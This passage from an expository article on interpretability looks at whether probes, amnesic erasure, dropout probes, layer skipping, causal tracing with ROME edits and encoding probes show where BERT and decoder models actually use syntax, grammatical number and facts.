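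Hanna and Mueller also tested whether a model repairs its first analysis once the ambiguity is resolved. They gave the larger Gemma-2-2b sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", followed by questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered 83% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for the other. If it had repaired its first analysis, the features behind its answers should have overlapped with those it had used to read the sentence. The overlap was 0% and 0.2% for the two types. The model didn't seem to build a new syntactic analysis either, since the most influential features mostly just promoted "yes" or "no".

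The negative result is less certain than the result of the intervention. In Pythia-70m, the selected features reproduced the full model's preference poorly, scoring 0.20 and 3.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the method can miss features that matter. Hanna and Mueller left out models like BERT because they see the words on both sides and so can't model word-by-word reading. Such models can still be used to study revision across layers. Switching role features at layers 2 and 3 of BERT would directly test whether they affect the entity type of "toronto".

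## What locating a property in a layer shows about its use

The sentence "layer 5 does parsing" can have four meanings, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The parse is readable from layer 5's vectors | the accuracy of a probe on that layer |
| The parse first becomes readable at layer 5 | cumulative scores and local gains |
| Layer 5 computes the parse | disabling parts of layer 5 and probing the layers above |
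| Later processing depends on the parse in layer 5's vectors | removing the parse from those vectors and measuring the effect on the output |

The 2019 measures address only the first two meanings. The mixing weights mostly address the first, and the expected layer addresses the second. Neither measure shows where BERT computes a label, because an earlier layer may have computed it in a form that the probe can't use. Dependence doesn't show where the computation happened either. If removing the parse from layer 5's vectors harms the output, layer 2 may still have computed the parse and passed it up to layer 5.

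### Why information outlasts its use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out how a layer in a modern decoder changes a word's vector:

output = input + attention update + feed-forward update

A word's vector at any layer is therefore its layer 0 vector plus all the updates so far. Suppose layer 3 raises a number that marks the word as plural from 0 to 4, and layers 4 to 9 together lower it by 0.5. The number is still 3.5 after layer 9, so a probe can detect there that the word is plural even if no layer above the fourth has used that information. BERT rescales its vectors after each addition, so the sum isn't exact, but information can persist in the same way.

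A later layer can subtract what an earlier one added, so information found in one layer may not persist. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B with the vector it was added to. In much of the first half of the network, the updates tended to point against the existing vector, which suggests that they were erasing information. From about the middle onward, the updates tended to strengthen the vector.

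A probe may detect a property at layers where BERT no longer uses it. For example, to choose between "goes" and "go" for a masked verb after "The boy that holds the keys", BERT needs the grammatical number of "boy". Suppose the masked position gets this information only through attention at layer 6, which reads the output of layer 5. Erasing the number from "boy" at any layer from 0 to 5 would then disrupt the choice of verb, while erasing it at layer 6 or above would have no effect. Yet a probe on "boy" could score equally well at all 13 layers.

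### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, ran this experiment on BERT-base with sentences from Wikipedia. They erased number with amnesic probing, a method that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). It starts with a linear probe, which has a weight vector θ and labels a word according to θ·h, where h is the word's vector. The next step removes the part of h that lies along θ:

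h′ = h − θ × (θ·h) / (θ·θ)

If θ is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), then θ·h is 10 and θ·θ is 25, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for h′ is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so it can no longer distinguish singular from plural. A new probe may still detect grammatical number along another direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure until no linear probe does better than guessing.

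The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost in choosing the verb when Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from one word at one layer.

| Layer | Erased from the noun | Erased from the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at the other layers, so the large losses come from the particular directions removed.

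Linear probes can recover grammatical number at the noun's position almost perfectly in every layer, but the choice of verb stops depending on that information after layer 8. At the masked verb's position, number becomes recoverable over the first seven layers, but erasing it there clearly harms the choice of verb only from layer 9 onward. Probing alone would therefore suggest that the model uses number at the noun in later layers than it does, and at the verb in earlier ones.

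At layers 7 and 8, erasing number from either the noun or the hidden verb barely lowers accuracy, although BERT still uses number to choose the verb. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the hidden verb to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but when they blocked attention from all words to the noun, it fell by up to 40. Number must therefore also travel through intermediate words, which seem to supply it to the verb's position after an erasure. So even if erasing a property at one position does no harm, the model may still use that property.

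Blocking attention in any single layer had almost no effect, so the evidence that bears most directly on where the network carries out a step doesn't identify one layer. The largest losses came from blocking attention across layers 2 to 8.

Even a perfect probe can rely on directions that the model doesn't use. One probe, trained on nouns and verbs together, identified whether each was singular or plural, but erasing the probe's directions at the masked verb hardly affected BERT's choice of verb. BERT uses largely separate directions for noun number and verb number.

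### Removing pipeline properties

Grammatical number isn't a step in the pipeline, but Elazar and colleagues had earlier applied the same method to part of speech, dependency labels, entities and phrase boundaries in BERT-base, and measured how well the model then predicted words. The next table shows the results for hidden words when each property is removed from the top layer, just before the word predictor. Without any removal, accuracy was 57.0% on the texts used for the first three properties and 57.7% on those used for the others.

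| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 (11.4) | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 (13.2) | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 (31.8) | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Entities | 90.7 (86.1) | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 (59.3) | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
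| End of a phrase | 83.2 (58.5) | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The probe's accuracy is 26 points above guessing for the start of a phrase and less than 5 points above it for entities, but removing entity information harms word prediction far more than removing phrase-start information. Probe accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much the model's last step depends on a property. Phrase boundaries may still matter in lower layers, where BERT has more processing left to do.

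The result for dependencies does not show whether BERT uses them, because removing random directions does exactly the same damage. Each round of removal takes out one direction per label, so 20 rounds with 41 labels nominally remove 820 directions from a vector that has only 768 dimensions, which leaves nothing useful. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, random removal alone accounts for 32 of the 51 points lost. The evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information is much stronger with 12 tags, where random removal accounts for only about 2 of the 24 points lost.

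The errors after the 12-tag removal also look like the result of missing part-of-speech information. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Accuracy fell by 66 points on determiners and 74 on conjunctions, but by only 9 on nouns. Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb in place of 200 before the removal and 3,982 after it.

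To check that the method hadn't removed too much other information, Elazar and colleagues gave back the correct labels, drawn from 12 tags, and retrained the word predictor. Accuracy on hidden words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. They treat this recovery as evidence that the removal was selective, but the correct tag is a strong hint about a hidden word, and BERT never had that hint originally. Its benefit could hide the loss of other information.

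They then removed properties from one layer at a time and let the layers above process the result. For hidden words, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could identify the tags accurately only toward the top layers. Removing entities mattered most at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries mattered most at layers 5 to 7. Part of speech comes first, as in the classical pipeline, but entities come before phrases rather than after them.

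The results were very different when the words were visible, as they were for the 2019 probes. The largest losses were at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points for part of speech and 31 for entities. Probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. Elazar and colleagues say their results conflict with the 2019 account, which places part of speech in the lower layers, and that their method identifies the layers "actually responsible" for processing.

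This conclusion goes too far, because removing a property late leaves few layers that could restore it. Removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from a higher layer lowered them by 17 to 46. Layer 11 could therefore be the most damaging place to remove part of speech even if BERT had computed it at layer 2. The experiment shows where removing part of speech harms word prediction, which is the fourth meaning of localization, while the 2019 order concerns the second.

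### Syntax stored more than once

Removing or changing a property can also miss information that the model uses. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) give the example of a vector that contains two identical copies of a parse. If the probe learns to use the second copy and the model uses the first, changing the vector until the probe's answer changes will have no effect on the model.

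Researchers tested for redundancy in BERT-base by splitting its layer 4 vectors into halves of 384 numbers and estimating how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the parse tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7. If these estimates are accurate, the halves share at least 2.2 + 2.6 − 2.7 = 2.1 nats of that information.

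Their remedy, the dropout probe, is trained with a random part of the vector hidden at each step. Because any one copy of the syntactic information may be hidden, the probe learns to use them all. The researchers then adjust a vector step by step until the probe gives a different parse, and pass the changed vector through the rest of the model.

One set of test sentences had the form "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall", with the verb before "tall" hidden. "Were" fits if "the girl and the dog" is the subject of that verb, and "was" fits if "the dog" begins a new clause. Changing BERT's internal representation to favor one parse shifted its predictions toward the matching verb. When the change used a probe for words' depth in the syntax tree, the effect was small or absent if the probe was trained without dropout, and much larger if dropout hid 40% of the probe's input during training.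 Probes trained with dropout also revealed effects in a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, where earlier work had found no use of syntax.

Tucker and colleagues' changes to the vectors usually had more effect in lower layers, but in Liu and colleagues' comparison, single-layer probes predicted dependency labels best at layer 8 of BERT-base. This difference fits the pattern for grammatical number, where information at its original position stops affecting the output once it has spread to other words' vectors. However, Tucker and colleagues match the changes by how well the new vector produces the probe output they want, not by how far the vector moves. Dropout probes may therefore produce larger effects partly because they alter more of the vector, including parts unrelated to syntax.

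In two versions of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing the parse never moved the predictions by more than one percentage point. Both models answered that the second sentence followed in every test case, so the result may reflect the test more than the models' use of syntax.

### Skipping and swapping whole layers

The experiments so far target one property. Removing a whole layer is cruder, but it tests the pipeline's assumption that later steps need the results of earlier ones. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped each pair of neighboring layers. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, but both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where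 swaps did less harm than deletions.

Lad and colleagues suspect that the connections that carry vectors past each layer are partly responsible. Unlike a conventional pipeline, a network with these connections can work like a group of shallower networks whose contributions add up, so losing one leaves the others in place.

This rules out a chain in which each middle layer performs one indispensable step, but not an order among steps that each take several layers. If parsing were spread over layers 4 to 10 and coreference over layers 11 to 18, swapping layers 6 and 7 would leave parsing before coreference. The experiment also measures only overall next-word prediction, so it can't show whether parsing or coreference gets worse.

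Csordás and colleagues examined how much later layers build on earlier ones. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school math problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured the relative change in each later layer's update. If a later layer normally adds a vector of length 5, and skipping an earlier layer changes that vector by a vector of length 1, the relative change is 0.2.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but still affected the final prediction. Skipping a layer in the second half only for the earlier words of a text had almost no effect on the words that followed, except for a few layers at the very top. The researchers conclude that the upper half mostly refines the prediction of the next word and computes little that later words use.

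If the decoder result also holds for linguistic properties, a probe could read a coreference link from a word's vector in the upper half of a decoder even though no later word uses it there. The noun's number in BERT is similar, since it stays readable to layer 12 but stops mattering after layer 8. The comparison is loose because the decoder experiment used math problems and did not isolate any linguistic property.

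Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that models use more layers on harder problems, as a model should if it solves one part of a problem and builds the next on the result. They found none, either for harder math problems or for questions that require more steps. Small models that they trained from scratch on math did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture alone doesn't prevent this. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models of different sizes and training methods also underuse their depth, but adds that the measures of depth need better validation.

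Csordás and colleagues trained a separate linear map from each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which fits the "stretching effect" that Tenney and colleagues saw in BERT's mixing weights.

One of their methods could be adapted to test the pipeline itself. It subtracts one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, leaving everything else unchanged, to test whether the later layer directly uses that update. In BERT, researchers could subtract the updates that make dependencies readable and check whether semantic roles become harder to read at the next layers. If they become harder to read than after subtracting other updates of the same size, that would be evidence that the semantic role step builds on the dependency step.

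### Locating a fact and changing it

Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the model normally relies on the layer where the researchers intervened. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.923.
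2. Add random noise to the layer 0 vectors of "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original vectors at a few neighboring layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

If it returned to 0.5, for example, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54.

The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer. Edits were not more successful at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

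These percentages exaggerate the contrast. At every layer tested except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the conclusion also held for other editing methods and goals, where the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

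Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit elsewhere can override them. Tracing can therefore show that the model carries the information in one layer even though an edit would be effective in another. The same distinction applies to a further result from Tucker and colleagues, who improved the question-answering model's scores on 288 difficult examples by inserting the correct parse at layer 4. The model can evidently use a parse supplied at that layer, but this doesn't show whether it normally has one there.

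### How much of a vector a property explains

A probe can read a property from a vector even if that property makes up only a tiny part of it. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) therefore reverse the direction with an encoding probe, which predicts the model's vectors from known features of each word. They measure the share of the variation the probe leaves unexplained, then leave out one set of features at a time to see how much that share grows.

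Suppose all the features together leave 50% of the variation unexplained. That figure rises to 53% without syntactic features, 62% without word meanings, and 75% without both. Of the 25 points added by removing both, only syntax can explain 3, only word meanings can explain 12, and either can explain the other 10. An ordinary probe may succeed on syntax entirely through this shared information, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

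Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base using about 180,000 word pieces. Their syntactic features included part of speech, dependency label and depth in the parse tree, and they represented word identity with context-free fastText vectors. Leaving out either set made the reconstruction worse, so BERT's vectors contain syntactic information beyond what word identity provides. At every layer, leaving out the word vectors worsened it more than leaving out the syntactic features.

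A probe can detect a property that explains little of a layer's variation. The clearest example came from a speech model fine-tuned to recognize speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the model's top layers with better than baseline accuracy, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation in those layers.

The ranking of syntax below word identity depends on the features chosen. Shen and colleagues warn that a feature set can explain more simply because it is larger or richer, and their syntactic set also includes a word's position and the length of the sentence. They also describe the method as observational. A property's share of the variation doesn't measure its importance to the model's output. Lasri and colleagues removed 22 directions, less than 3% of the dimensions, from the hidden verb's vector at layer 10 of BERT-base, and accuracy in choosing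 the verb fell by 29 points.
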